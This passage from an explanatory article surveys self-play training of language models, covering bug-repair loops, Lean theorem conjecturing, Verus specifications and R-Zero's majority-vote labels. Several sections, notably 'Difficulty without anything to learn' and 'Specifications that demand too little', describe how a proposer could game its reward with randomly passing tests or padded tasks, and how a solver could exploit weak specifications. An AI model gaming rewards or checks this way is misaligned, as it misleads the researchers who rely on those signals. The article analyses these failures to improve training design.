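The original code passes the selected tests, so every accepted bug has at least one known repair. The solver may find a different one.

Before a bug reaches the solver, it has to pass seven checks:

- The test files exist in the original project and include every file whose tests the proposer weakened.
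- The proposer's program for reading test results works.
- Enough tests pass on the original code.
- The bug changes enough files.
- It makes enough of the passing tests fail.
- The weakened tests hide some of those failures.
- Every changed file contributes to the bug.

For the last check, the system restores the changed files one at a time and requires each restoration to make at least one failing test pass. This stops the proposer from padding a bug with irrelevant changes. The check would also reject a bug that requires repairing two files before any test passes, although such bugs could be useful for training.

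The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s:

reward = −1 if the bug fails a check, −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

For valid bugs, this reward is 1.8 times the Absolute Zero reward, minus 0.8. With eight attempts, the average reward therefore peaks at the same true success probability as the Absolute Zero reward, about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the peak at around 0.2.

If the solver's changes leave some tests failing, the system can use the altered code as a new task, with the original code as a known repair. Wei and colleagues wanted these tasks because failed repairs resemble the mistakes programmers make, while deleted code mostly gives practice in rebuilding missing parts. They don't make further tasks from failed attempts at these new ones, because those would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

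The self-play training started from a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Over 150 training steps, the model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a model trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests. The benchmarks describe problems in words and the self-play tasks never did, so the skill carried over to a different kind of instruction. The typical measurement error on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, much smaller than the 10.4-point gain.

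### Is it easier to break code than to mend it?

Breaking code is clearly easier than repairing it in the sense that one command can delete a hundred lines whose function may take hours to restore. It is less obvious that a model can break code in ways that it finds hard, but possible, to repair.

When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model for bugs, it tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, which offered little to learn from. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and combining removals with reversals of past improvements worked best. The harder bugs therefore depended a good deal on the researchers' instructions and on the projects themselves.

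Wolf and colleagues measured how often a model writes bugs that are neither too easy nor too hard for it to fix. They had Qwen3.5-27B write bugs for real Python projects and then try to fix each valid one three times. Only 9.8% of its proposals were valid bugs that it fixed once or twice. Training the proposer to aim for such bugs raised the share to 19.6% on unfamiliar projects.

Wei and colleagues report no separate test of whether the proposer can fix its own bugs without its notes, but the solver's attempts come close to one because both roles use the same weights. The failed repairs that the system turns into new tasks show that the model sometimes introduces bugs it then fails to fix. They do not report the distribution of solve rates, which would show how often this happens.

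As with other planted tasks, a low solve rate could also mean that the solver lacks information rather than skill. The solver may be able to work out what a deleted function did from the restored tests and the rest of the project, but not an arbitrary constant that appears nowhere else, and the checks accept both kinds of bug.

### Does it help to reward difficulty?

Wei and colleagues also tried a reward that did not depend on the solver. It gave the proposer 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that failed. The resulting model did almost as well as the one trained with a reward based on the solve rate. They suggest that the proposer could not learn what makes a bug hard from the solve rate, because an estimate from eight attempts is too noisy and a single number carries too little information.

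The proposer is still useful. A model trained only to repair a fixed set of bugs from earlier runs did worse than one that kept writing new bugs. A model trained only to plant bugs also did worse, and its repair ability declined. New tasks from the current model seem to help even when the model isn't rewarded for making them difficult. This is consistent with Absolute Zero, where an untrained proposer produced most of the benefit.

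Jiang and colleagues trained a model on planning problems and found that rewarding the proposer for structure worked better than rewarding it based on the solve rate. The proposer's reward is the product of three factors: whether optimisation software can solve the problem, whether the proposer's own code gets the same result, and the problem's structure. The structure factor counts variables and constraints that play a real part in the problem, and it favours constraints that share variables. It also penalises duplicates, so a large problem made of a hundred unconnected copies of a small one would earn less reward. The system adjusts its structural targets to match problems that the solver finds moderately difficult, so the solve rate still has an indirect influence. The trained model matched others that had relied on human-written training problems, though it used none.

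A correct result doesn't show that the solver modeled the problem correctly. The system checks the best achievable value, such as the lowest delivery cost, and during training it accepts anything within 1%. If a solver overlooks a limit on the number of vans but the cheapest plan happens to stay within that limit, the solver still gets the right cost and earns the full reward.

### Difficulty without anything to learn

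Rewarding difficulty may have helped little so far, and rewarding it more strongly could do harm. Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable proposer could earn the maximum reward while the solver learned nothing. This can't happen in chess, where stronger play by one side gives the other something to learn from.

The proposer's simplest trick is to write a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time. If the system requires repeatable results, the test can compute pass or fail from the text of the solver's code, so that each repair gets a fixed but arbitrary result. The test can also be written to always pass the original code. Wei and colleagues' system makes this harder by requiring that the test files come from the original project, but the proposer still writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results. Even a proposer that could not interfere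 with the tests might plant a random fault and scramble the whole project to hide it.

The proposer can also earn high rewards without cheating or inventing new kinds of task. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can keep adding digits, or it can chain together tasks that the solver usually gets right. A solver that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes a chain of six steps about 26% of the time, which is the solve rate that earns the proposer the most reward. If practice raises the solver to 95% per step, a chain of 26 steps brings the solve rate back to about 26%. Every task is valid and has a correct answer, and the solve rate stays ideal for the proposer, but the solver improves at only one narrow skill.

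Wei and colleagues present these as theoretical strategies and do not report that their model discovered any of them. Wolf and colleagues did observe a related narrowing. To avoid running the solver on every task, they trained a small predictor of difficulty and used its predictions to reward the proposer. The proposer's tasks narrowed to one topic. Requiring high scores from several predictors at once reduced the problem.

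To prevent such strategies, Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on large and varied collections of real code and stopping training before the proposer moves far from its original instructions. They get better tasks by limiting how well the proposer learns to maximise its reward. This precaution is sensible, but it conflicts with the hope that self-play could continue indefinitely.

### When every program is valid

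*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case of separating whether a task has a correct answer from whether it is worth solving. The proposer writes programs in a tiny language in which every string of symbols runs and produces output. The solver sees only the output and predicts it one byte at a time, so there is always a correct answer. Both models start with random weights and no knowledge of text, images or anything else.

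Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the proposer for output that was hard to predict. They rejected the idea because a program can make any sequence harder by inserting random bytes. Instead, they reward programs that continue what the solver has recently been learning:

reward = | g · P(θ_half − θ_now) |.

Here g is the gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the solver's weights would affect its error on the new output. θ_now is the current weights, θ_half is the weights from halfway back through training, and P adjusts the scale of each weight's change. The gradient is close to zero when the solver has mastered a sequence, and when the sequence is random it should have little to do with the direction in which the weights have been moving. The reward is large when the solver can still learn from the sequence and what it learns builds on what it learned earlier.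 Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several in small experiments.

Within 512 rounds, the proposer had written programs that produce Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, with values that wrap around at 256. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these in 164 million randomly drawn programs. New solvers also did better when trained on programs the proposer wrote later in the run than on those it wrote earlier.

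To test whether the solver learned anything general, they measured how well it predicted web text, images, music, speech, computer code and DNA without training on any of them. Its error fell predictably as they spent more computation C, following the formula

error = E + A × C^−α,

where E is a floor that the error approaches. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the error above the floor. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. This does not mean that self-play produces better predictions of text. The exponent measures how quickly the error approaches its floor, and the floor is higher for a model that has never seen any text.

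Programs drawn from a fixed random distribution led to much slower improvement. Training on randomly generated grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, which have a grammar-like structure, but worse for images, music and speech.

The reward may contribute less than these results suggest. In a test with 1-million-parameter models, a solver trained on random programs needed 7.75 bits to encode each byte of text, barely better than the 8 bits of blind guessing, while one trained with the full method needed 5.34. When Cowsik and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the programs in each round, the solver needed 5.96 bits, so about three-quarters of the improvement remained. Other parts of the method, such as altering and reusing earlier programs, may account for much of that remaining improvement.

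All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Code World Model. Cowsik and colleagues also used text and DNA to choose training settings, though not to train the models. Self-play gave the solver a head start when they later trained it on real data. On sound recordings, it levelled off after 320 million bytes of training data, compared with 496 million for a model that started from scratch, not counting the computation used for self-play. By the end, most of the difference in accuracy had disappeared. The solver also can't learn facts about the world, such as the name of a city, from the proposer's programs, however many it writes.

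## Formal verification: statements that the proposer cannot prove

A proposer that plants an answer or runs a program to get one has the answer before the solver starts work. In formal mathematics, the proposer can state a theorem without knowing how to prove it, or even whether it is true, because a proof checker such as Lean can check any proof the solver proposes. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025), the proposer's prompt specifies that its theorems "do not need to be true". Before the solver tries to prove a theorem, Lean checks only that it is correctly written and doesn't follow directly from one already in the library.

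A proposer can also plant theorems by starting from known facts, applying rules of logic until it reaches a new statement, and keeping the steps as the proof. Some earlier systems collected such statements from failed proof attempts. Dong and Ma (2025) argue in *STP* that these statements are likely to be easier than the theorems the solver was trying to prove. A conjecture stated without a proof can be arbitrarily hard. The proposer is then in the position of Professor Grouse in Pessiland, who can set hard problems but can't show the class the answers.

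### False, unprovable or just hard

The drawback is that failures become difficult to interpret. Suppose a solver makes eight attempts to prove each of these statements, and every attempt fails:

- If n is a positive whole number, 61n² + 1 is never a square. This is false, but the smallest counterexample is n = 226,153,980, the solution to Fermat's challenge of 1657.
- Any infinite set of points on a line can be paired off one to one with either the whole numbers or all the points on the line. This is the continuum hypothesis. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it, and Lean's axioms don't settle it either.
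- 8 and 9 are the only neighbouring whole numbers that are both squares, cubes or higher powers of smaller whole numbers. This is true. Eugène Catalan conjectured it in 1844, and Preda Mihăilescu proved it in 2002.

All three have a solve rate of zero, so the usual reward is the same for each, even though a stronger solver might one day prove the third and no solver will ever prove the other two.

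One remedy is to accept a proof of either the statement or its negation. Adamczewski (2026) used this rule in *OEIS Open*, which gave language models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The rule makes the statement about 61n² + 1 a valid task, because a single counterexample disproves it. The continuum hypothesis remains impossible, and Adamczewski notes that any of the 492 conjectures could in principle also be impossible to prove or disprove.

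A solver that can choose whether to prove or disprove a statement may give up on a proof too quickly. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) uses a prompt that describes it as a fallacy to conclude that a statement is false because one cannot prove it. Under this prompt, the solver may switch to disproving the statement only if it has a counterexample that Lean can check or a rigorous proof of the negation.

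Repeated failure to prove a conjecture is still some evidence that it is false. Suppose half of a batch of conjectures are false, and the solver has a 5% chance of proving each true one in a single attempt. After 32 attempts at each conjecture, it will have failed to prove about 19% of the true ones, so about 84% of the unproved conjectures will be false. If the chance per attempt is only 0.1%, it will fail to prove about 97% of the true ones, and the share of false conjectures will rise only from 50% to 51%. Repeated failure therefore helps identify false conjectures only when the solver has a reasonable chance of proving the true ones, which by definition it lacks when they are too hard for both models.

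### Self-play Theorem Prover

In 2024, Gabriel Poesia and colleagues built a forerunner of today's systems, an agent that started with nothing but axioms and learned to state and prove its own conjectures. It ran for five rounds in a simplified formal language that guaranteed well-formed conjectures. Dong and Ma took the idea to Lean and Isabelle, two proof checkers that mathematicians use, and ran about 50 rounds with a model that already knew some mathematics. One model plays both roles in their system, Self-play Theorem Prover:

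1. The proposer receives a theorem that the solver has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses. Some prompts replace the lemma with a trivial one, which leaves the proposer free to go in any direction.
2. It writes a related conjecture.
3. The solver makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each theorem in a fixed dataset that it has not yet proved. The system limits the number of conjectures so that they take up no more than half of the attempts.
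4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of statements that it proved less than half the time.
5. The proposer trains on the conjectures that pass a set of filters.

To pass, a conjecture must be proved in between one and eight of 32 attempts, and at least one of the successful proofs must use the lemma from the prompt. The system then ranks the conjectures by the ratio of their shortest proof's length to their own length and discards the lowest fifth, since a long statement with a short proof is probably more cluttered than deep.

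Finally, it gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the theorems that are still unproved. In early runs without this step, the proposer drifted towards algebra even when its prompts concerned number theory. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) still lists a narrow choice of topics among the method's weaknesses.

One prompt contained the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The proposer generalised it to 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive integer n. The new statement is harder but can be proved in a similar way, by expanding the power and using the fact that x is not negative.

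Like the designers of other loops, Dong and Ma want tasks that the solver sometimes gets right, but the dataset had too few. At one point in the Isabelle run, the solver made 2.5 million attempts at dataset theorems it had not yet proved, and only 131 succeeded (about one in 19,000). Training on so few proofs had almost no effect. By contrast, the solver proved at least 47% of the proposer's conjectures.

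### What the self-play runs proved

The main Lean run lasted 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures, 241 million attempted proofs and 51.3 billion tokens, mostly on machines with 128 of Google's TPU-v4 chips. By the end, the system had proved 28.5% of the 89,221 statements in LeanWorkbook, its main dataset. The best earlier result was 13.2%, from expert iteration, which repeatedly attempts a fixed set of theorems and trains on the successful proofs.

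Dong and Ma then retrained the model on the proofs it had collected. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it proved 65.0% of miniF2F, a set of high-school problems, while a model that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point proved 54.9%. Dong and Ma's model also solved eight of 644 problems from the Putnam university competition. In early 2025, its results on both sets were the best for models that write a whole proof in one go.

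With 128 attempts per problem, the starting model proved 50.4% of miniF2F and the final model proved 61.2%. The conjectures contributed only part of this gain. When Dong and Ma left the proofs of conjectures out of the final retraining, the model still scored 58.3%. This comparison understates the value of the conjectures, though, because practice on them had helped the model find many of the other proofs.

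LeanWorkbook also contains many false statements because it was translated automatically from informal mathematics. Dong and Ma examined 20 of its unproved statements by hand and judged that 13 were unprovable. One of these is that g(1) = g(1)² implies g(1) = 1, which is false when g(1) is 0. From this sample, they estimated that a perfect solver could prove only 39% to 69% of the dataset.

At least one of the seven statements they judged provable is also false. It is the claim that if a and b are different natural numbers and a + b divides a² + b², then ab + 4 ≤ gcd(a, b)⁴. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and for a = 0 and b = 1 the inequality becomes 4 ≤ 1. So even people who look for false statements can mistake one for a hard theorem.

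Dong and Ma report no such check on the proposer's own conjectures. Up to 53% of them went unproved, and we can't tell from the results how many of those were false. The proposer got no credit for any unproved conjecture, so training discouraged hard true conjectures as much as false ones.

### Conjectures that are hard for a bad reason

Lean can guarantee that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem was worth proving. One of Dong and Ma's sample conjectures concerns positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1. The second of its two parts is the inequality 1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4. Each bracket equals 1, so the inequality reduces to 3 ≥ 3/4.

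Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, note that the proposer in Poesia's system also made its conjectures longer and more complicated rather than deeper. They model mathematics as a network that links two theorems if every solver of a given type would find them about equally hard. The proposer moves along these links, and the solver trains on the theorems the proposer finds. If every finite group of theorems has enough links to theorems outside it, the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

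But the solver could reach that number by proving variations on the same arithmetic. Of two equally large sets of theorems, one can be close to much more new mathematics than the other. Chen and Li therefore suggest counting the theorems within a few links, in a network of theorems, of those the solver can prove, and they design a proposer that tries to increase this count. Their results are purely theoretical, and their network leaves out the false statements that real proposers also write.

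### Adding a Guide

Bailey and colleagues use a third role, the Guide, to keep conjectures relevant and simple. They started with 3,323 theorems in Lean, from school to undergraduate level, and set out to prove as many as possible. In each round, their proposer, the Conjecturer, is given each target theorem the Solver has not yet proved and writes one related statement for it. This statement should be easier to prove than the target and help with proving it. The Solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement. It trains on its correct proofs, except proofs of statements it proves more than half the time.

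The Guide rates each new statement for its relevance to the target (0 to 5), the complexity of its conclusion (0 to 4) and whether it has redundant assumptions (0 for no, 1 for yes). If the complexity is 3 or 4, the Guide's score is 0. Otherwise,

Guide's score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

The proposer's reward is this score times 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, and the system then rescales the rewards within each batch. For example, a statement with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant assumptions scores 6. If the Solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward before rescaling is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The proposer still gets no reward for statements that the Solver never proves or that are among the easiest 30%.

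All three roles start from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The Guide learns to format its ratings correctly and then stays fixed. Its rubric contains a good deal of human judgement, because Bailey and colleagues read the conjectures from a long trial run and rewrote the instructions to penalise the faults they found.

Without the Guide, the proposer eventually wrote mostly statements whose conclusions were several claims joined by "or". More than 80% of its statements had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the targets' length. Adding claims this way is an easy way to make a statement harder. To prove "A or B or C", a solver has to prove only one of the three, but it first has to find one that it can prove. A proposer can take an easy statement and add alternatives the solver cannot prove, and the solver will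 waste some of its attempts on them.

The system without a Guide also produced far more conjectures that the Solver could prove, yet it proved fewer of the targets. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimated that the system would level off at 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, and this difference is 1.6 points, so the benefit of the Guide is probably real but small.

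Showing the proposer the theorems that the Solver was trying to prove mattered more. Without these targets or a Guide, the proposer wrote many suitably difficult statements, but the system did no better than reinforcement learning on the targets alone. A proposer that was given targets but not trained did better, although the Solver soon mastered the kinds of statement it wrote.

### Self-guidance against reinforcement learning

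Bailey and colleagues tuned three methods that train only on the target theorems and compared the system with the Guide against the best of them. The system with the Guide overtook that method's estimated final level in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated final level was 7% higher. It overtook Self-play Theorem Prover after about a million attempts. After about 200 rounds and 6.3 million attempts, it had proved more targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model could prove with four attempts at each.

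The comparison method failed to prove 1,346 of the targets in 4 million attempts. The self-play system proved almost 10% of these in 8 million attempts, including attempts at its own conjectures. Part of this difference comes from how Bailey and colleagues selected these targets, since a second run of the comparison method would probably prove some that the first had missed.

They also examined the last 300 targets the system proved. As the Solver got closer to proving one of these, more of the statements written for it became suitable for training. We would expect this if the statements were stepping stones to the target, but it could also happen because the Solver was getting better at everything.

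### Why the proposer needs a solver that varies its answers

The solver's training method can leave the proposer with nothing to learn from. Bailey and colleagues also tried training the Solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The Solver's entropy, which measures how much its outputs vary, fell rapidly. It began to write almost the same proof every time, so its eight attempts at a statement tended to all succeed or all fail.

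Solve rates then bunched at 0 and 1, where the proposer gets no reward, so it stopped improving. The estimated final level was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play. With the method Bailey and colleagues chose, the solver's entropy stayed stable and the proposer kept learning.

A solve rate therefore depends on the solver's choice of method as well as on the task. If the solver alternates between a correct method and an incorrect one, the task appears moderately difficult. If it settles on the incorrect one, the same task appears impossible, and the reward is the same as for a false conjecture.

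### Specifications for programs

*Propose, Solve, Verify* applies formal checking to programs. Its proposer writes specifications for Verus, a tool that checks programs in the language Rust. A specification states what a program may assume about its input and what must be true of its output. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, it would say:

- The list is not empty.
- No number in the list is greater than the result.
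- The result is in the list.

The solver writes the program and hints that help Verus prove the program meets the specification for every possible input. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. Verus should never accept a program that breaks the specification, but it sometimes rejects a correct one whose hints are insufficient.

The system prompts its proposer rather than training it. The prompt shows 12 earlier specifications, each labelled by how often the current solver meets it in ten attempts: easy (at least 80%), medium (20% to just under 80%), hard (more than 0% but under 20%) or impossible (0%). It then asks for new specifications, in equal numbers for each label. A specification that the solver meets 5% of the time has a 60% chance of being labelled impossible after ten failures, so the label mixes specifications that no program can meet with ones that are merely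 hard.

The proposer had only partial control over difficulty. The solver's success rate averaged 55% on specifications the proposer was asked to make easy, 45% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones, and it varied widely within each group.

In each round, the system trains a fresh copy of the original 3-billion-parameter model on one verified program for every specification that the solver has satisfied. It doesn't penalise failures, because Verus may have rejected a correct program. The main experiment took about 24 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

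The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt. Training started from the specifications in Dafny2Verus, without human-written solutions, so only MBPP and HumanEval test the solver on unfamiliar problems:

| Method | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus, an earlier method that only prompts a model | 24.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Training on the original specifications only | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
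| Full self-play | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Self-play without checking the programs | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Self-play without difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Self-play with the same examples in every prompt | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |

The check on programs mattered by far the most. Without it, the solver trained on its own mistakes, and self-play did worse than training on the original specifications on Dafny2Verus and HumanEval and about the same on MBPP. Removing the difficulty labels did much less harm, in line with what Wei and colleagues found when they stopped rewarding their proposer for hard bugs. Changing the examples in the prompt helped because it made the specifications more varied, which more than doubled the number that the solver could learn from.

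Spreading the same number of proposals over several rounds also helped. The solver reached 21.0% on Dafny2Verus with 1,000 new specifications in a single round, and 42.3% with 200 in each of five rounds. The proposer could adapt to the solver between rounds, but the solver also got more chances to retry earlier specifications, so better proposals may not explain the whole difference.

### Specifications that demand too little

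Verus confirms that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes anything useful. If the proposer leaves out the third condition in the example above, a program can ignore the list and always return 2,147,483,647, the largest value that Rust's standard 32-bit whole numbers can hold. No number in any list can be greater, so Verus accepts the program.

A specification can also contain contradictory assumptions, such as that a list is both empty and not empty. No input satisfies them, so any program passes. Similarly, in Lean, a theorem that assumes x < 0 and x > 1 can be proved whatever it concludes about x.

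*Propose, Solve, Verify* filters specifications before they reach the solver, and on average 47.7% of the distinct ones pass. But the filter tests only whether Verus can read the specification. It fills in a dummy program that assumes something false. Any conclusion follows from a false assumption, so any specification Verus can read will pass, however little it requires.

A solve-rate reward would give a proposer nothing for a specification that the solver always meets. Here there is no such reward, and the solver trains on a verified program for every specification it meets, including the easiest. A weak specification can do more harm if it looks hard. Suppose the solver usually attempts the intended program and fails to prove it correct, but occasionally produces a shortcut that meets the specification without doing what was intended. The specification then appears hard, and only the shortcut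 enters the training set.

The researchers do not measure how many of their specifications are weak. The gains on MBPP and HumanEval, which have human-written specifications, suggest that weak ones did not dominate training. A partial test would be to check a few deliberately useless programs, such as one that always returns the same number, against each specification and discard the specification if Verus accepts any of them.

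### Did a later solver prove what the proposer could not?

With a proof checker, researchers can measure this directly by saving the conjectures that nobody could prove when the proposer wrote them and giving them to a later solver. None of these three self-play studies reports doing this. In Self-play Theorem Prover and in Bailey and colleagues' system, the proposer writes new conjectures in every round, and neither study follows up on the unproved ones. *Propose, Solve, Verify* keeps its old specifications and retries them in later rounds, so its records should contain the answer, but the published results do not.

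The measurement would need a control, because the early model might prove a conjecture on the 33rd attempt after failing 32 times. The early model and the later solver should get the same number of new attempts. Letting both try to prove the negation would also identify some of the false conjectures.

The closest evidence comes from conjectures that people wrote. In Adamczewski's test, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures, some by disproving them, with a limit of $50 on each. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of 100 chosen at random, with a limit of $200. A solver can therefore settle statements that had no known proof when somebody posed them. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, though, so the people who posed them might have proved some with more effort.

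## Training without an outside checker: majority votes and hidden documents

A proof checker can verify an answer that nobody knew before, and running a program can produce one, but many questions, such as algebra word problems or questions about history, allow neither. For these, a self-play system has to get its reference answers from the models themselves or from text written by people. R-Zero uses the majority vote among the solver's attempts. SPICE and Search Self-play let the proposer read documents that the solver does not see.

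### R-Zero: a vote in place of a checker

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model and train them in turn. Each round has two halves:

1. The solver stays fixed while the proposer trains for five steps. The proposer's prompt asks for a mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each problem ten times.
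2. The proposer stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. Its most frequent answer becomes the majority label. A question enters the training set if three to seven of the ten attempts gave that answer. The solver then trains for 15 steps, earning 1 when it matches the label and 0 when it doesn't.

The proposer has to supply a final answer with each problem, but the label comes from the vote. If a is the share of attempts that gave the most frequent answer, the proposer's reward is

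reward = max(0, 1 − 2|a − 0.5| − c/B).

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and c is the number worded similarly to this one, including itself. Without the repetition penalty, the proposer earns 1 if five of ten attempts agree, 0.6 if three or seven agree, and 0 if all ten agree.

Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with a theorem. If a solver earns its reward with probability p, its distance from the best possible solver is at least a constant times p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. But "best" here means earning the most reward, which in R-Zero means always agreeing with the majority vote.

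The table shows average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems written by people:

| Starting model | Before training | With an untrained proposer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

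All four models improved in every round, although nobody had given them any problems or answers. The smaller Qwen3 model gained 6.5 points, 5.5 of them in the first round. With an untrained proposer, that model gained less than a third as much, so training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero.

### The labels get worse

To check how often the vote was right, Huang and colleagues compared the labels on 200 questions per round with GPT-4o's answers. The share that matched fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. They conclude that the questions were getting harder, because the first-round solver got 59% of the first set right but only 47% of the third. But invalid questions would also lower both the share of matching labels and the solver's score, since GPT-4o's answer to a question without a correct answer is arbitrary.

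With Gemini as the reference, the labels of the 4-billion-parameter model looked worse. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which one model played both roles:

| Round | Labels right, separate models | Maths score | Labels right, one shared model | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
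| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The shared model declined after a single round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

Wrong labels probably explain only part of the decline. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half its labels were right, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were still right. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on its own output also makes a model's answers less varied and exaggerates its biases.

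*Self-Questioning Language Models* reports gains from a similar vote on simpler problems. After a 3-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic problems it had set itself, its accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers rose from 79.1% to 94.8%. On linear equations, its accuracy rose from 44.0% to 60.0%. A control run that rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the right format reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations. So most of the gain in multiplication came from the vote, but most of the gain in algebra required no information about which answers were right.

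### When more votes make a wrong label more certain

The model set itself the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, dropped the decimals and answered 235. The correct value is about 235.69. If most attempts drop the decimals, 235 becomes the label, and the solver is rewarded for the mistake.

More attempts would not help. Suppose that 30% of a solver's attempts at a problem are right, 40% share one wrong answer, and the remaining 30% are all different. If a coin toss settles ties, the label comes out as follows:

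| Attempts in the vote | Label is the right answer | Label is the shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 100 | 11% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

A vote over many attempts reliably finds the solver's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. If 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one, training rewards the wrong answer and makes the solver less likely to give the right one. R-Zero would accept this question, because 40% agreement gives the proposer a reward of 0.8 and passes the filter.

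Majority voting helps when the right answer is the most common one. On the third-round questions, the majority-vote labels matched GPT-4o's answers 63% of the time, while single answers from the three rounds' solvers matched them 45% to 50.5% of the time.

Majority voting limits how hard the tasks can be, because a question whose answer the solver rarely finds will get a wrong label. Planted answers and program runs don't have this limit. Training on correct labels can still make the solver more consistent, which may help it with harder questions in later rounds.

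### Why 50% agreement does not mean a hard question

The proposer's reward measures how much the solver's answers disagree, and answers can disagree for several reasons. Here are three invented cases:

| Question | The solver's ten answers | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| A difficult integral | Five right, five different wrong ones | Right |
| "How many even numbers are there between 1 and 10?" | Five attempts answer 5, five answer 4 | Whichever answer wins the tie |
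| A probability puzzle with a tempting mistake | Five share the mistake, three are right, two give other answers | Wrong |

Each question earns the proposer the full reward of 1, before any repetition penalty. In the second case, the answer depends on whether "between 1 and 10" includes 10, which the question leaves unclear, so the solver hasn't made a mistake.

Huang and colleagues expected their filter to remove poor questions, because very low agreement among answers often means that a question is ambiguous or nonsensical. The filter does remove nonsensical questions that get ten different answers. But when a question has two reasonable readings, the level of agreement tends to be in the middle of the range that the filter accepts.

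### How the filter concentrates invalid questions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Questioning the Questions*. They ran R-Zero on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, only 27.64% were valid.

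These figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one. This is probably because nine or ten attempts often give the same answer to a valid question, so the filter discards it as too easy. A question with contradictory conditions has no correct answer for the attempts to converge on, and the filter keeps questions with partial agreement. As the solver gets better at valid questions, flawed ones also become an easier way for the proposer to produce disagreement among the solver's attempts.

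Li and colleagues classified 1,317 invalid questions from the training sets of the first five rounds. The most common faults were contradictions (28.9%), lack of a solution (27.5%), ambiguity (23.9%) and missing information (13.7%).

To test whether such questions do harm, they trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model, repaired them for the second version while trying to keep their difficulty the same. The model's average mathematics score was 46.17 without this training, 46.54 after training on the original set, and 49.91 after training on the repaired set. Training on the original set, two-fifths of which was invalid, therefore raised the score by only 0.37 points. Some of the difference between the two sets may be due to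 other improvements that GPT-5.6-Sol made while rewriting the questions.

### Repeats in disguise

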